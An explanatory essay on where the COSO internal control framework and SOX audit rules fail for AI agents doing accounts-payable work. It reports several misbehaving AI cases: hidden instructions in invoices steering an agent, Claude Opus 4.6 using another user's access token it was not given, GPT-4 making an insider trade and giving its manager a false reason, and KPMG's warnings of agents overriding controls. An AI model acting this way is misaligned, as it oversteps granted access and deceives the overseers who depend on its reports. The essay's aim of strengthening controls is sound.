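# Where the COSO Internal Control Framework's Assumptions Fail for AI Agents

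## What the COSO framework assumes about the people in it

The COSO framework is a set of criteria for judging whether an organization's internal control works. Internal control consists of the arrangements that help an organization run its operations effectively, report reliably and obey the law, including approvals, reconciliations, limits on who may commit the company's money, and supervision. Most US public companies use COSO's criteria to assess their internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), the part that affects their financial statements. Their auditors use the same criteria to form their own opinion on it.

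The COSO framework was written for organizations in which people did the work. Companies have since begun to give some of that work to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that plan and carry out multi-step tasks by calling software tools. An agent can read a supplier's invoice, choose the account it belongs to and enter it in the ledger, but unlike an employee, it can't lose its job if the entry is wrong. How much this difference matters depends on how much employees' fear of losing their jobs contributed to internal control.

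### From a fraud inquiry to a control standard

The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) was founded to examine why people falsify accounts, which probably explains why so much of its framework concerns character and motive. Five professional bodies set it up in 1985: the American Accounting Association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, Financial Executives International, the Institute of Management Accountants and the Institute of Internal Auditors. After a run of accounting scandals that began in the 1970s, they sponsored an independent inquiry, the National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting. It is usually called the Treadway Commission after its first chairman, James C. Treadway Jr., a former commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The inquiry studied what COSO calls "the causal factors that can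 lead to fraudulent financial reporting" and reported in 1987, with recommendations for companies, auditors, regulators and educators.

COSO published its first framework in 1992, and the current version, *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013), keeps the 1992 definition. It defines internal control as a process "effected by an entity's board of directors, management, and other personnel" to provide reasonable assurance that the entity will meet its objectives in operations, reporting and compliance. The framework adds that internal control is "not merely about policy and procedure manuals, systems, and forms", but about people and what they do at every level of the organization.

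According to the Journal of Accountancy, the biggest change in 2013 was a list of 17 explicit principles, which turned concepts from the 1992 text into requirements that users could check one by one. COSO also widened the reporting objective beyond published financial statements. *COSO updates internal control framework* (IAS Plus, 2013) reports that the 1992 version would count as superseded after December 15, 2014.

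### Five components and seventeen principles

COSO divides internal control into five components. The control environment is the base and covers standards of conduct, board oversight, structure, competence and accountability. Risk assessment identifies what could stop the organization from meeting its objectives. Control activities, such as approvals, verifications and reconciliations, are what most people think of as controls. Information and communication gets the right facts to the people who need them, and monitoring activities check that all five components still work.

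The first five principles belong to the control environment. In wording close to COSO's own, they are:

1. The organization demonstrates a commitment to integrity and ethical values.
2. The board demonstrates independence from management and oversees the development and performance of internal control.
3. With board oversight, management establishes structures, reporting lines, and appropriate authorities and responsibilities in pursuit of objectives.
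4. The organization demonstrates its commitment to attract, develop and retain competent individuals, in line with its objectives.
5. The organization holds individuals accountable for their internal control responsibilities in pursuit of objectives.

A footnote in the COSO framework defines "organization" as the board, management and other personnel, so when an organization demonstrates integrity, some group of these people is demonstrating it.

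Principles 6 to 9, on risk assessment, require an organization to set clear objectives, analyze risks, consider fraud specifically, and watch for changes that could upset the system of internal control. Principles 10 to 12 cover the choice of control activities, general controls over technology, and the policies and procedures that put controls into practice. Principles 13 to 15 cover the quality of information and its communication inside and outside the organization. Principles 16 and 17 require the organization to evaluate the five components and promptly report deficiencies to whoever can correct them.

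COSO requires each component and each relevant principle to be "present and functioning", and a company with a major deficiency in any of them cannot conclude that its internal control system is effective. If principle 5 cannot sensibly be applied to an AI agent that posts invoices, the company has a gap in a required element.

### Why public companies have to satisfy it

COSO is a private body, so its framework binds nobody directly. The framework's force comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the collapses of Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify each annual and quarterly report. They must also certify that they have evaluated the company's controls and have told the auditors and the audit committee about significant deficiencies and any fraud by people with a significant role in those controls.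 Section 404 requires management to assess internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) every year and publish the result. For larger companies, it also requires the outside auditor to report on ICFR.

Neither section names COSO. SEC rules require management to use a suitable, recognized framework, and most companies choose COSO's. *AS 2201* (2007) is the standard for audits of ICFR issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the 2002 act created to oversee the auditors of public companies. Paragraph .05 requires the auditor to use the same framework as management. The auditor must obtain reasonable assurance about whether any material weakness exists, meaning a flaw or combination of flaws that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented or detected in time. ICFR is ineffective if it has even one material weakness.

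An amended version of AS 2201 takes effect on December 15, 2026. It changes paragraph .09, on planning the audit, and adds paragraph .99, but does not change the paragraphs discussed below.

### Where the audit standard needs a person

Paragraph .25 requires the auditor to evaluate the control environment, including whether "sound integrity and ethical values, particularly of top management, are developed and understood", which assumes there is someone who can understand them. The auditor also assesses management's philosophy and operating style, and whether the board or audit committee understands and exercises its oversight role. According to paragraph .51, documentary evidence of management's philosophy might not exist, in which case the auditor has to rely on talking to people and watching how they behave.

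The tests of individual controls also assume that people do the work. A control passes the design test in paragraph .42 if it would meet its objectives when "persons possessing the necessary authority and competence" operate it as prescribed. To test operation under paragraph .44, the auditor determines whether the control works as designed and "whether the person performing the control possesses the necessary authority and competence". Under paragraph .38, the auditor questions staff about their understanding of the company's procedures during a walkthrough, which follows one transaction from its origin to the ledger. Before relying on the work of the company's own staff, the auditor must judge their objectivity, which paragraph .18 defines as the ability to do the task "impartially and with intellectual honesty".

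Paragraph .47 lists factors that affect the risk associated with a control, and therefore how much evidence the auditor needs. They include the competence of the personnel who perform or monitor the control, changes in key personnel, and whether the control "relies on performance by an individual or is automated". The PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry less risk if the IT general controls around it (over access, program changes and computer operations) are effective.

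AI agents differ from the software that AS 2201 has always accommodated. Nobody asks whether the duplicate-invoice check in an accounting system has integrity, because the check follows fixed logic and the IT general controls give assurance that no one has tampered with that logic. Questions about authority and competence apply instead to the people who built and maintain the check. An agent doesn't follow fixed logic, and it takes over a step where someone used to exercise judgment.

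*Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), a paper by the consultancy Uniqus Consultech with contributions from the head of internal audit at the data company Snowflake, lists four assumptions that agents call into question. Two concern staff: an identifiable person makes each judgment, and job roles are enough to keep incompatible duties apart. The other two are that software behaves the same way each time and changes only through managed releases. Paragraph .47 offers only these two categories, staff and software, and an agent fits neither well.

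Diana Mugambi, a finance manager and former Big Four auditor, goes further in *Compliance Week*, arguing that the controls that followed Sarbanes-Oxley worked because they "aligned accountability with human behavior". She says extending them to AI leaves a mismatch between how a company makes decisions and how it enforces accountability for them. Her article is an opinion piece and offers no cases. Whether she is right depends on what accountability does for an ordinary control, which an example of someone doing an ordinary job can help show.

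### What keeps an accounts-payable clerk honest

In this invented example, an accounts-payable clerk works at a listed manufacturer, with supports around the job that come from COSO's text. The clerk matches each supplier invoice to a purchase order and a goods receipt, codes it to an account, posts the liability and adds the invoice to a weekly payment proposal. A controller releases the payments. Another team maintains the vendor master file, which holds the approved suppliers and their bank details. In the last week of December, the purchasing manager asks the clerk to post an invoice for goods that nobody has received.

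Principle 1 is supposed to make the clerk balk. COSO expects employees to develop "the same attitudes about right and wrong" as their managers show, so the company partly shapes the clerk's conscience. COSO appeals to reputation with a question it suggests asking before a hard decision: "Would it reflect negatively on the individual or the organization?" Discipline puts the clerk's career at risk, with penalties that run from a warning and coaching to probation and termination. COSO warns that penalties lose their "deterrent value" when a company applies them inconsistently, keeps them trivial or never publicizes them. The companion volume that COSO published with the framework includes an example of legal exposure, in which Best Fit Shoes has a policy of responding to theft and bribery by dismissing the employee, revoking all access privileges and filing formal charges.

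A hotline can connect a clerk to the independent board that principle 2 calls for. In another of COSO's examples, an outside firm runs an anonymous hotline for a food distributor and reports potentially illegal acts and financial reporting improprieties directly to the legal department and the audit committee. This works only if the directors care about their own reputations and the clerk's conscience is stronger than the fear of reprisal.

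Principle 3 depends least on anyone's character. COSO has senior management use organizational charts to set out authority and responsibility. Our clerk may post invoices up to a limit, but may not release payments or change bank details. The accounting system blocks some of the forbidden acts, and the clerk avoids the others because they are disciplinary matters.

In principle 4, on competence, COSO holds that people gain skills "largely from professional experience, training, and certifications" and that they show competence in their attitude and behavior as well as their knowledge. The company hires, trains, mentors and evaluates people, and tries to retain them. A clerk, for example, studies for a bookkeeping certificate because it leads to a better job and, after working through two year-ends, knows to call the warehouse when a goods receipt is missing in late December.

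Principle 5, accountability, works mostly through pay and promotion. COSO says that rewards can be money, equity, recognition or career progression, and that people who breach the standards of conduct should forgo them. The companion volume describes a forest products company that ties 30% of the potential bonus to its core values. The volume also describes a chief financial officer who makes each finance manager certify the absence of fraud, which COSO presents as an ordinary part of holding people to account. A clerk's boss who has to sign such a statement will want to hear about odd invoices.

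Career concerns can also weaken controls. COSO acknowledges that undue pressure can lead employees to circumvent processes or commit fraud, and the clerk may feel such pressure if the purchasing manager has some say in the clerk's next promotion. Principle 5 therefore includes a duty to watch the pressures that the company's own incentives create.

### How far companies let agents post or pay

Before considering an agent in the clerk's role, we should know how much transaction authority companies give agents in practice. Transaction authority is permission to initiate, approve, post or pay a transaction without a person acting on each one.

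Uniqus Consultech reports that agents now "read invoices, prepare accruals, apply cash, route exceptions, and initiate actions". In its payables example, the agent extracts the invoice data, matches it to orders and receipts, proposes the account coding and flags anomalies. Separate matching and tolerance checks then send routine items to a payment proposal and exceptions to people. Releasing the payment requires an independent authorization that the agent can neither satisfy nor alter. The consultancy's recommended starting limits include no changes to bank details without independent authorization and no posting or payment beyond an approved amount.

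Letting an agent post without human review is closer to accepted design. COSO's guidance *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) describes a reconciliation agent that posts automatically only when its confidence in a match exceeds a validated threshold and no policy exception applies. Everything else goes to a queue for human review. Several parties must approve any change to the threshold, and a sample is checked afterwards to confirm accuracy.

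The agent does not release money in either example. But both documents mainly advise companies on how to set up an agent, and one comes from a firm that advises companies on these controls. They are therefore better evidence of what careful companies aim for than of what the average company does. The recommended limit on payments implies that some agents may pay small amounts on their own, but it is unclear how common this is.

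### The same desk with an agent at it

Suppose the manufacturer replaces the clerk with an agent that has about the same authority. It matches and codes invoices, posts those below a limit, and builds the payment proposal. The controller still releases the payments, and the other team keeps the vendor file.

| Support | For the clerk | For the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conscience | Unease at a false entry, and attitudes learned from managers | Missing as COSO describes it; model training and written instructions are a partial substitute |
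| Career | Pay, promotion, the next employer's reference | Missing |
| Personal reputation | Standing among colleagues and in the trade | Missing; the vendor and the agent's human owner have reputations of their own |
| Legal exposure | Dismissal and criminal charges | Missing; liability can fall only on people and companies |
| Speaking up | Questions to a supervisor, or the hotline | Substitute: rules that route exceptions to a person |
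| Limits on authority | Job description, approval limit, system access | Substitute, and often a stronger one: permissions that software enforces |
| Competence | Experience, training, certificates | Substitute: tests on the company's own cases before and after launch |
| Correction after a breach | Warning, coaching, probation | Substitute for the repair (new instructions, narrower access); none for the deterrent |
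| Someone who answers for the work | The clerk, then the supervisor | Substitute: a named human owner |
| Bonuses, retention pay, career planning | Needed to keep a good clerk | Never needed |
| Guarding against the worker's own greed or debts | Needed | Never needed for the agent itself; still needed for anyone who can instruct it or feed it documents |

Several of these entries are debatable, especially conscience. A developer can train a model to refuse plainly dishonest requests, and a company can write its code of conduct into the agent's instructions, but whether the resulting behavior holds up under commercial pressure is an empirical question. COSO expects values to spread through employees watching how their bosses handle hard decisions, and AI agents clearly have no counterpart to that process.

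The substitute that current guidance relies on most is a named owner. COSO's 2026 document calls for one for each generative AI tool or platform, and Uniqus Consultech gives the reason that "Agents cannot be accountable". The 2013 framework provides a precedent, since it lets a company outsource a process while management, in COSO's words, "retains ultimate accountability" for it. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because an outsourced payables department has its own clerks, with jobs and reputations, and a supervisor who can dismiss them. An agent's vendor has a commercial reputation to protect, but nobody on its staff looked at the December invoice.

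A good part of traditional fraud control exists because a clerk might invent a supplier to pay off gambling debts. An AI agent has no such motive, but an outsider can hide an instruction in the text of an invoice, and the agent may follow it. Fraud controls therefore have to address the outsider's motive instead of the clerk's. Uniqus Consultech recommends including this risk in the company's fraud assessment.

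A made-up example shows what the four missing supports contribute. Suppose a false invoice would bring the clerk $5,000, and discovery would cost the clerk $200,000 in lost pay, lost prospects and legal bills. If the supervisor opens three invoices in every hundred, without saying which, the 3% chance of discovery carries an expected loss of $6,000, so even a clerk with no conscience does better by staying honest. The sampling therefore helps discourage fraud in the ninety-seven unopened invoices too. If an agent does the clerk's job, the supervisor can still use the sample to find errors and estimate how common they are, and the owner may fix the agent's instructions as a result. But the sampling doesn't deter the agent, because the agent has nothing to lose. The accuracy of the ninety-seven unopened invoices depends entirely on how well the agent works and on whatever other checks they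 pass through.

### The comparison is with fallible people

COSO expects people to make mistakes, so it would be unfair to compare an AI agent with a clerk who always follows the policy manual. COSO writes that "the realities of human frailty" limit internal control, because people decide under time pressure, with the information at hand and with biases of their own. It says internal control can provide reasonable but not absolute assurance. Its list of inherent limitations includes faulty judgment, simple errors, management override of controls, and collusion, which COSO notes can let two or more people get around a control that would stop any of them alone.

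Deterrence never helped much against the first two. A clerk who transposes two digits is not weighing the chance of prosecution, and an agent that transposes fewer digits is an improvement in that respect, even if it lacks a conscience. This is the best argument for replacing clerks with agents, and it may well be decisive for routine matching. The usual defenses against error (a second approval, a reconciliation, a duplicate check) don't depend on the first worker's motives, so they also work for agents, provided that the second check is really independent of the first.

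The effect of agents on override and collusion is harder to judge. Both are deliberate acts, and one obstacle to them is a subordinate who refuses to go along, or who goes along and later tells the audit committee. That refusal comes from the supports that are missing in the table. In the December case, the purchasing manager had to persuade a clerk who could say no, remember the conversation and repeat it to an auditor. An agent that posts nothing without a goods receipt can't be persuaded to make an exception, which closes off one way of overriding the control. But someone with access to edit the agent's instructions or raise its posting limit has a quicker way, and only the controls over that access can prevent them from using it.

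## COSO's 2026 guidance and who its principles now apply to

COSO's February 2026 guidance on generative AI treats an agent's instructions as part of the company's technology. The company should lock and log them like the settings of an accounting system, so that nobody can quietly edit them to get around a control. The principles on integrity, oversight, structure, competence and accountability then apply to the people who own the agent, configure it, review its work or oversee it from the board, not to the agent itself.

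### Guidance that leaves the framework as it was

Five people wrote the guidance, led by David Wood, an accounting professor at Brigham Young University. The others were two more academics, Scott Emett and Marc Eulerich; Jason Guthrie, who oversees the validation of new audit technology in the Americas for the accounting firm EY; and Jason Pikoos, director of modern finance at Meta. COSO commissioned the work, and its board commented on it.

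According to KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026), COSO frameworks go through a formal issuance process and set authoritative expectations, while COSO's 2026 guidance only helps companies apply the existing framework. KPMG adds that the guidance is not a complete list of risks or controls. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* similarly recommends that companies treat the guidance as building on the 2013 framework and "not as a prescriptive rulebook".

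A company could therefore ignore the guidance and still have effective ICFR if it meets the 17 principles some other way. In practice the guidance will probably carry more weight, because COSO advertises "minimum control expectations" for each use of generative AI, and an auditor who finds an agent with no owner can now cite a COSO publication.

### Five characteristics and eight capabilities

COSO bases its advice on five characteristics of generative AI. Its outputs are probabilistic and can be "confidently wrong", so controls should require evidence to support them. Models, prompts (the written instructions a model receives) and data change often. Generative AI multiplies errors as easily as good work. Almost anyone can start using it, which produces "shadow AI" outside formal channels. It can also help with its own governance, for instance when several independent models check the same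 output.

The five characteristics that COSO wants companies to design their controls around don't include the power to act. All five could be true of a chatbot that never accesses the ledger. COSO does count agents as generative AI, since an appendix extends the definition to models that plan, execute and adapt multi-step tasks. It also warns, in its passage on fraud risk, that agents bring "excessive agency".

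COSO then sorts uses of generative AI into eight types by what the system does, because products and vendors change too quickly to sort by. The right-hand column of this table applies each type to the invented manufacturer's payables agent.

| Capability type | COSO's example | The payables agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Taking details from customer support emails | Reads the supplier's invoice |
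| Data transformation and integration | Standardizing product categories across online shops | Converts the supplier's units into the warehouse's |
| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Matching invoices to purchase orders | Matches the invoice and posts it |
| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Running reconciliations and assigning follow-up tasks | Decides what to do when documents disagree |
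| Judgment, forecasting and insight generation | Predicting customer demand | Picks the account for an unusual purchase |
| AI-powered monitoring and continuous review | Spotting equipment failures in sensor data | Flags possible duplicates |
| Knowledge retrieval and summarization | Condensing a new privacy regulation | Looks up the company's coding policy |
| Human–AI collaboration | Writing code that a programmer reviews | Drafts the note a supervisor reads about an exception |

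One agent doing one clerk's job covers all eight capabilities. If the manufacturer followed Uniqus Consultech's advice to register each capability in each workflow on its own row, this agent would take up eight rows. KPMG warns that assessing risks capability by capability can miss problems that show only across the whole process, such as information that is damaged as it passes between steps. COSO acknowledges that a single workflow can draw on several capabilities and gives three examples, but none of them lists workflow orchestration among its main capability types.

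### How COSO handles an agent that runs a workflow

Workflow orchestration matters most for an agent with transaction authority, because it includes choosing what to do next. COSO defines it as AI agents that "coordinate and perform multi-step tasks with minimal human input". In COSO's example, an agent pulls the trial balance (the list of ledger accounts and their balances), runs reconciliations and analyses, opens and assigns follow-up tasks, escalates exceptions and compiles a package for someone to review, but it does not post entries or make payments.

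The detailed profile in the appendix is mostly about routing, meaning who or what handles an item next. COSO lists four risks: routing rules that break segregation of duties, faulty policy logic, unapproved changes to the routing, and priorities that nobody can explain. It recommends a process steward for each workflow and approval by several parties before anyone changes the configuration. It also recommends that the company simulate routing changes before they go live, show users the reason for each routing, and write down the expected logic so that it can detect departures from it. In the profile's one worked example, an internal audit department's system sent workpapers to a junior employee because an "expertise" field was wrongly tagged. The steward then added a second check for high-risk work.

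These controls suit a workflow with predefined paths, which is mostly what COSO's profile assumes. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) describes a looser arrangement, in which a system pursues a high-level goal and can change its strategy and actions as it works. One of KPMG's questions for management is whether the agents follow a programmed sequence or an agent decides the path.

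Suppose a supplier bills the manufacturer for 1,200 bolts, but the warehouse has recorded 100 boxes. A fixed workflow sends the mismatch to a person. An agent told to resolve discrepancies might search old emails for the box size, find nothing, ask the supplier, accept the answer that a box holds twelve, and post the invoice. It would then be relying on the supplier, who is seeking payment, for evidence of delivery. Nobody would have changed a routing rule, so there would be no change to simulate or approve. To prevent this, the company would need to limit what the agent may do, for example by barring it from posting an invoice on a supplier's word alone, instead of mapping what it will do.

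### People under principles 1 to 5, models under principle 11

COSO's 2026 advice on the control environment is almost entirely about employees. It applies principle 1 through an acceptable use policy, principle 4 through training and recruitment, and principle 5 through consequences for people who misuse a system or neglect to oversee it.

Principle 11, on general controls over technology, covers the AI system itself. COSO tells companies to treat models as "configuration items", an IT term for components whose changes an organization records and controls. COSO includes the products of any further training and the indexes a model uses to look up documents. Access restrictions, change management and segregation of duties apply as they would to "any other IT asset". Prompts, connections to data sources and transformation rules get the same treatment, with a version history, an approval process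 and a plan for reversing changes. For processes with significant impact, COSO also wants an AI "bill of materials" detailed enough to support an investigation or audit, with items such as logs of prompts and outputs, the model version, its parameters and any plugins.

In the December case, a purchasing manager facing an agent instead of a clerk might ask a systems analyst to add a line to the agent's instructions so that it accepts the purchasing department's word for a delivery that never happened. Under principle 11, someone else has to approve the change, and the log keeps both the old and new wording. Uniqus Consultech calls an untracked edit like this "an unauthorized program change that happens to be written in English". The approval requirement restores some of the protection the company lost when an agent replaced the clerk, because another person again has to go along with the scheme.

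Configuration control helps less when an agent's behavior changes but its recorded configuration does not. A hidden instruction in a supplier's invoice can change what the agent does. A vendor can also alter a model without changing the name customers use to call it, and Uniqus Consultech recommends running the same test cases repeatedly to catch this. It also notes that reviewers' corrections may accumulate in an agent's memory and alter what it does later. KPMG asks whether an orchestrator agent, which directs other agents, may choose the model for each task. If it may, the agent is selecting something that the company's change process is meant to control. The company could approve a short list of models in advance, but it would then have to test the workflow with each of them.

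### What the board sees

On principle 2, COSO says the board "must have visibility into GenAI use and associated risks". It suggests a responsible AI committee with members from legal, compliance, IT and risk. The committee would receive regular reports on adoption, risk indicators, incidents and material changes to high-impact uses, and tell the board what it needs to know. Oversight bodies should be able to challenge assumptions, request independent validation and order corrective action.

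The 2013 principle also requires the board to be independent of management, but the committee could weaken that independence in practice. COSO's implementation roadmap has a committee of much the same makeup approve high-impact uses, so directors would hear about an agent from the managers who approved it. The directors could ask for independent validation, but only if they knew enough about the agent to see the need for it.

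COSO doesn't say how much a board should know about any one agent. Uniqus Consultech says the audit committee should see the value and volume an agent processes, how autonomous it is, which accounts it affects, any boundaries it has crossed, and which of its models the vendor plans to withdraw. The committee should also ask whether management has tested suspending the agent and recovering afterwards. These details are more useful to a director than an adoption figure, which doesn't show whether an agent can post a $2 million invoice late on December 31.

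### Who owns the agent

Under principle 3, COSO wants each tool or platform to have a named owner who is responsible for its objectives, risk profile and controls, has the authority to make necessary changes, and is accountable for the outcome. COSO also recommends a responsibility matrix, often called a RACI matrix, which shows who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. For the payables agent's standing instructions, a systems analyst might be responsible for the wording and the head of accounts payable accountable for it. The company would consult the controller and inform the staff who clear exceptions. It would fill in similar rows for the other assets COSO names, which are user prompts, retrieval datasets and transformation rules.

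Such a matrix shows who answers for the instructions, but it has no row for the decision to take the supplier's word about the bolts. The head of accounts payable is presumably accountable for that decision, but may have learned of it from a log or not at all. Ownership can also easily become vague. COSO's own sample inventory entry, for a tool that extracts invoice data, lists a department, "AP Ops", as the owner.

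An owner's authority is limited when the agent is built into a vendor's accounting software. KPMG warns that the customer may be unable to see or control important parts of how the vendor governs and secures the model. The owner may be able to narrow the agent's permissions or switch it off, but can't fix the model. Companies usually rely on a SOC 1 report for assurance about outside systems. In this report, an independent auditor examines a service provider's controls relevant to its customers' financial reporting. KPMG cautions that standard SOC 1 reports may not cover all the risks from agents.

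### Tool, privileged actor or participant

COSO treats the agent as a governed tool, whereas KPMG recommends treating agents as "privileged system actors". Privileged accounts, such as an administrator's, can do things that ordinary accounts can't, and companies have long restricted and logged them. KPMG wants companies to do the same with agents by limiting their access to what the task requires, making their actions traceable, and giving people a way to intervene or shut them down. It warns that shared service accounts weaken the audit trail, which is a good reason to give each agent its own identity.

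Some of the risks KPMG lists would be odd to attribute to a tool. Under "goal misalignment", it says an agent that prioritizes finishing its task may exploit loopholes, miss the business context and even override controls. It also says agents may "rationalize" one another's inaccurate output, because checking that output may fall outside their own task. KPMG cites no cases of either, so these are warnings about what could happen, and the firm advises companies on such risks.

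In a 2026 preprint on Sarbanes-Oxley that has not been peer-reviewed, Alex Li goes further and treats the agent as an "autonomous participant" in financial reporting. Li identifies what Sections 302 and 404 assume about controls, then finds properties of agents that violate those assumptions. An earlier version of the preprint lists the assumptions: people design, operate and monitor the controls; a company can identify the operators and hold them accountable; and control activities are deterministic, observable and reproducible. Li finds six structural gaps, describes three scenarios that might amount to a material weakness, and proposes agent-specific additions to the COSO framework.

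Li's central finding is "epistemic opacity in the certification chain". A chief executive relies on other people's work when certifying the company's reports, and Li argues that the certification gives less assurance when part of that work comes from an agent whose reasoning nobody can follow. In the earlier version, Li writes that the certification "becomes" attenuated because the executive cannot meaningfully evaluate the process. In the later version, Li writes that it "may be" attenuated, and only when material processes depend on logic that is opaque, nondeterministic (able to give different outputs for the same input) or impossible to reconstruct for an audit.

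An AI agent's opacity matters most when nobody can reconstruct afterwards what the agent relied on. That is a narrower problem than nondeterminism, and better logs might solve part of it. An executive can't see a human controller's reasoning either, and two controllers might well set aside different amounts for the same lawsuit. But the executive can ask the controller to explain the figure, and the controller has signed off on it.

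If the bolts invoice turned out to be false, each reading would lead the company to look for a different cause. Under COSO's reading, it would look for a missing or faulty instruction, and the owner would add or correct it. Under KPMG's, it would ask why one agent could both write to suppliers and post invoices, and might remove one of those permissions. That is probably the better fix because it also blocks variants of the problem that nobody has thought to forbid. Under Li's, it would ask whether the chief executive could properly have certified the quarter while an agent was settling such questions by itself.

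COSO's reading and KPMG's are compatible, and Uniqus Consultech in effect combines them. Its version of principle 3 requires both a named owner and technical limits on the authority of "non-human actors". Li disagrees with them and thinks the framework itself needs new provisions.

### Whether the framework is still sound

COSO concludes that its framework "remains a durable foundation", provided that companies understand what is different about generative AI when they apply it. In its press release, COSO says that generative AI doesn't change the purpose of internal control but requires companies to apply the principles with "renewed rigor, clarity, and traceability". Financial Executives International (FEI) takes the same position. Its FEI Daily article *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?* says that COSO's framework and Sarbanes-Oxley "remain sound", although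 neither was designed for AI systems that make or influence reporting decisions. FEI is one of COSO's five sponsors, so its endorsement isn't independent, and the article also promotes FEI's own AI control framework, which costs $195.

The main argument for the claim is that the 2013 framework never prescribed a technology. A company can assign authority and responsibility whether it keeps its books on paper or with a language model. This makes the claim hard to refute, because principles this general would still apply after almost any invention. A company could accept all 17 principles and still not know how to control its payables agent. A fairer test is whether a company can use the framework, as COSO now applies it, to tell a well-controlled agent from a badly controlled one.

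An agent fails under COSO's guidance if one person can secretly edit its instructions, if a department adopted it without telling anyone, or if it posts material entries that nothing else checks. Under principle 6, COSO also has companies ask whether generative AI is the right tool, since simpler software is sometimes more reliable. The manufacturer's duplicate-invoice check, for example, can stay as ordinary code. *Considering Recent COSO Guidance*, an article from the Tennessee Society of CPAs, says that the framework still applies and that the difficulty comes from how companies have traditionally applied it, through repeatable and traceable controls with defined logic.

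The framework is much less helpful for an agent that chooses its own steps. As a workaround, FEI Daily describes testing the system's outcomes instead of auditing its inner workings. FEI's framework offers four approaches: human review, performance testing, comparison of several models, and monitoring through data analytics. COSO's guidance lists the same four and adds third-party validation.

Testing outcomes may be enough for routine matching, but the bolts invoice could easily pass such a test. If a box really does hold twelve, the posted amount is correct even though the agent reached it in a faulty way, and the next supplier may be lying. Performance tests would reveal this weakness only if they included suppliers who lie. A human reviewer could also catch it, but only if shown the evidence the agent relied on as well as the match it produced.

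Mugambi makes a related objection in Compliance Week's *SOX was built for humans. AI doesn't fit that model*. She says existing escalation procedures assume the company can question a specific person or role about a decision. The named owner in COSO's guidance is such a person. But the owner of the payables agent can explain only the agent's instructions, and may know no more than the auditor about why it accepted what the supplier told it.

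COSO also says little about retiring an agent. Uniqus Consultech points out that the roadmap has no separate step for it, and recommends revoking a retired agent's credentials as strictly as a departing employee's. It also recommends keeping the records that support financial statements the company has already issued, because they may be impossible to reconstruct later.

COSO could address retirement and much of the trouble with agents that choose their own steps by writing better guidance on workflow orchestration. Neither problem obviously requires changing the 17 principles. Li's case for new provisions would be much stronger if there were a principle that the people around an agent could not satisfy on its behalf. The most likely candidate is principle 5, on accountability.

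## Codes of conduct tested on agents under commercial pressure

Companies usually meet principle 1, on integrity and ethical values, with a code of conduct. At the invented manufacturer, the accounts-payable clerk receives the code in the first week, signs for it, and takes a yearly course on awkward situations. Breaking the code leads to discipline. The 2013 framework also requires management to check whether people follow the code and to deal promptly with anyone who doesn't.

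The company issues the code to tell the clerk what it expects. By signing, the clerk gives up the excuse of not having known, which helps the company if it later dismisses the clerk. The course teaches the clerk to recognize situations the code covers, and discipline shows everyone else that the company is serious about the code.

A company could take an agent through much the same steps. It can put the code in the agent's instructions, so the agent, unlike the clerk, receives it again with every task. If asked, the agent will state that it has read and accepts the code. But it would probably say the same about a very different code, and the company can't use the statement to hold it accountable later. Training an agent is closer to training an employee, though the model's developer does most of it. After a breach, the company can enforce the code only by repairing the agent.

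COSO recommends an acceptable use policy for generative AI that lists the data nobody may enter, such as health records, sets expectations about avoiding bias, prohibits unfair or illegal uses, and commits the company to transparency. COSO also wants everyday reviews and decisions to reflect these values. But the policy addresses the people who use the system, so a company could follow it fully while its AI purchasing agent told suppliers about competing offers that didn't exist.

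### Prompts, training and permissions

Suppose the manufacturer wants its agent never to misstate another supplier's prices. It could write that rule in the prompt, or choose a model whose training has made it unlikely to misstate prices even when nobody mentions the subject. It could also have software hold back any email that quotes a price missing from the purchase records.

The prompt is the easiest of the three to write and change, but it only works if the model follows it even when doing so is costly. A disposition from training can cover cases the company never thought of, but the company doesn't control it and may get a different one with the next version of the model. Some developers publish the standards they train toward, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. A company that buys access to Claude can read the constitution but can't enforce it.

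Permissions don't depend on the agent's inclinations. They work well for acts that software can recognize, such as a payment above a limit, but software would have much more trouble recognizing a false story about a supplier's retirement. Permissions also fail if the agent can find credentials it wasn't given. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, Anthropic's testers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to submit a code change without giving it the credentials it needed. The model found another user's access token and used it without asking.

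### The trading experiment of 2023

*Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023) describes an early test of whether a model would put its employer's wishes above a profitable trade. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had OpenAI's GPT-4 manage a simulated stock portfolio. Messages told the model that the firm was doing badly and needed better results, and its search for promising trades went poorly. It then received a tip about an unannounced merger. The model had been told that management disapproved of insider trading.

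GPT-4 usually made the trade anyway. When it reported to its manager, it usually gave a different reason for buying the shares. The experimenters also varied the pressure, the risk of getting caught and the wording of the instructions. Instructions that discouraged illegal conduct made the trade less likely.

GPT-4 is several generations old, so we can infer little about current models from how often it misbehaved. The study's design remains more relevant because it tests separately whether an agent knows a rule, follows it under pressure, and admits breaking it, whereas a signed acknowledgment concerns only knowledge of the rule.

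### A business judged by its bank balance

Vending-Bench is the most detailed public test of how agents behave in business. Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company in San Francisco, has an agent run a simulated vending machine. The first version mainly tested whether agents could stay on task. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reports that in some runs even the better models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into "meltdown" loops.

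The second version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, adds temptation. The agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make money. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with customers. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers demand costly refunds. Andon Labs based these complications on its experience with real vending machines. It also partnered with Anthropic on the office shop in *Project Vend*. In a separate arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another.

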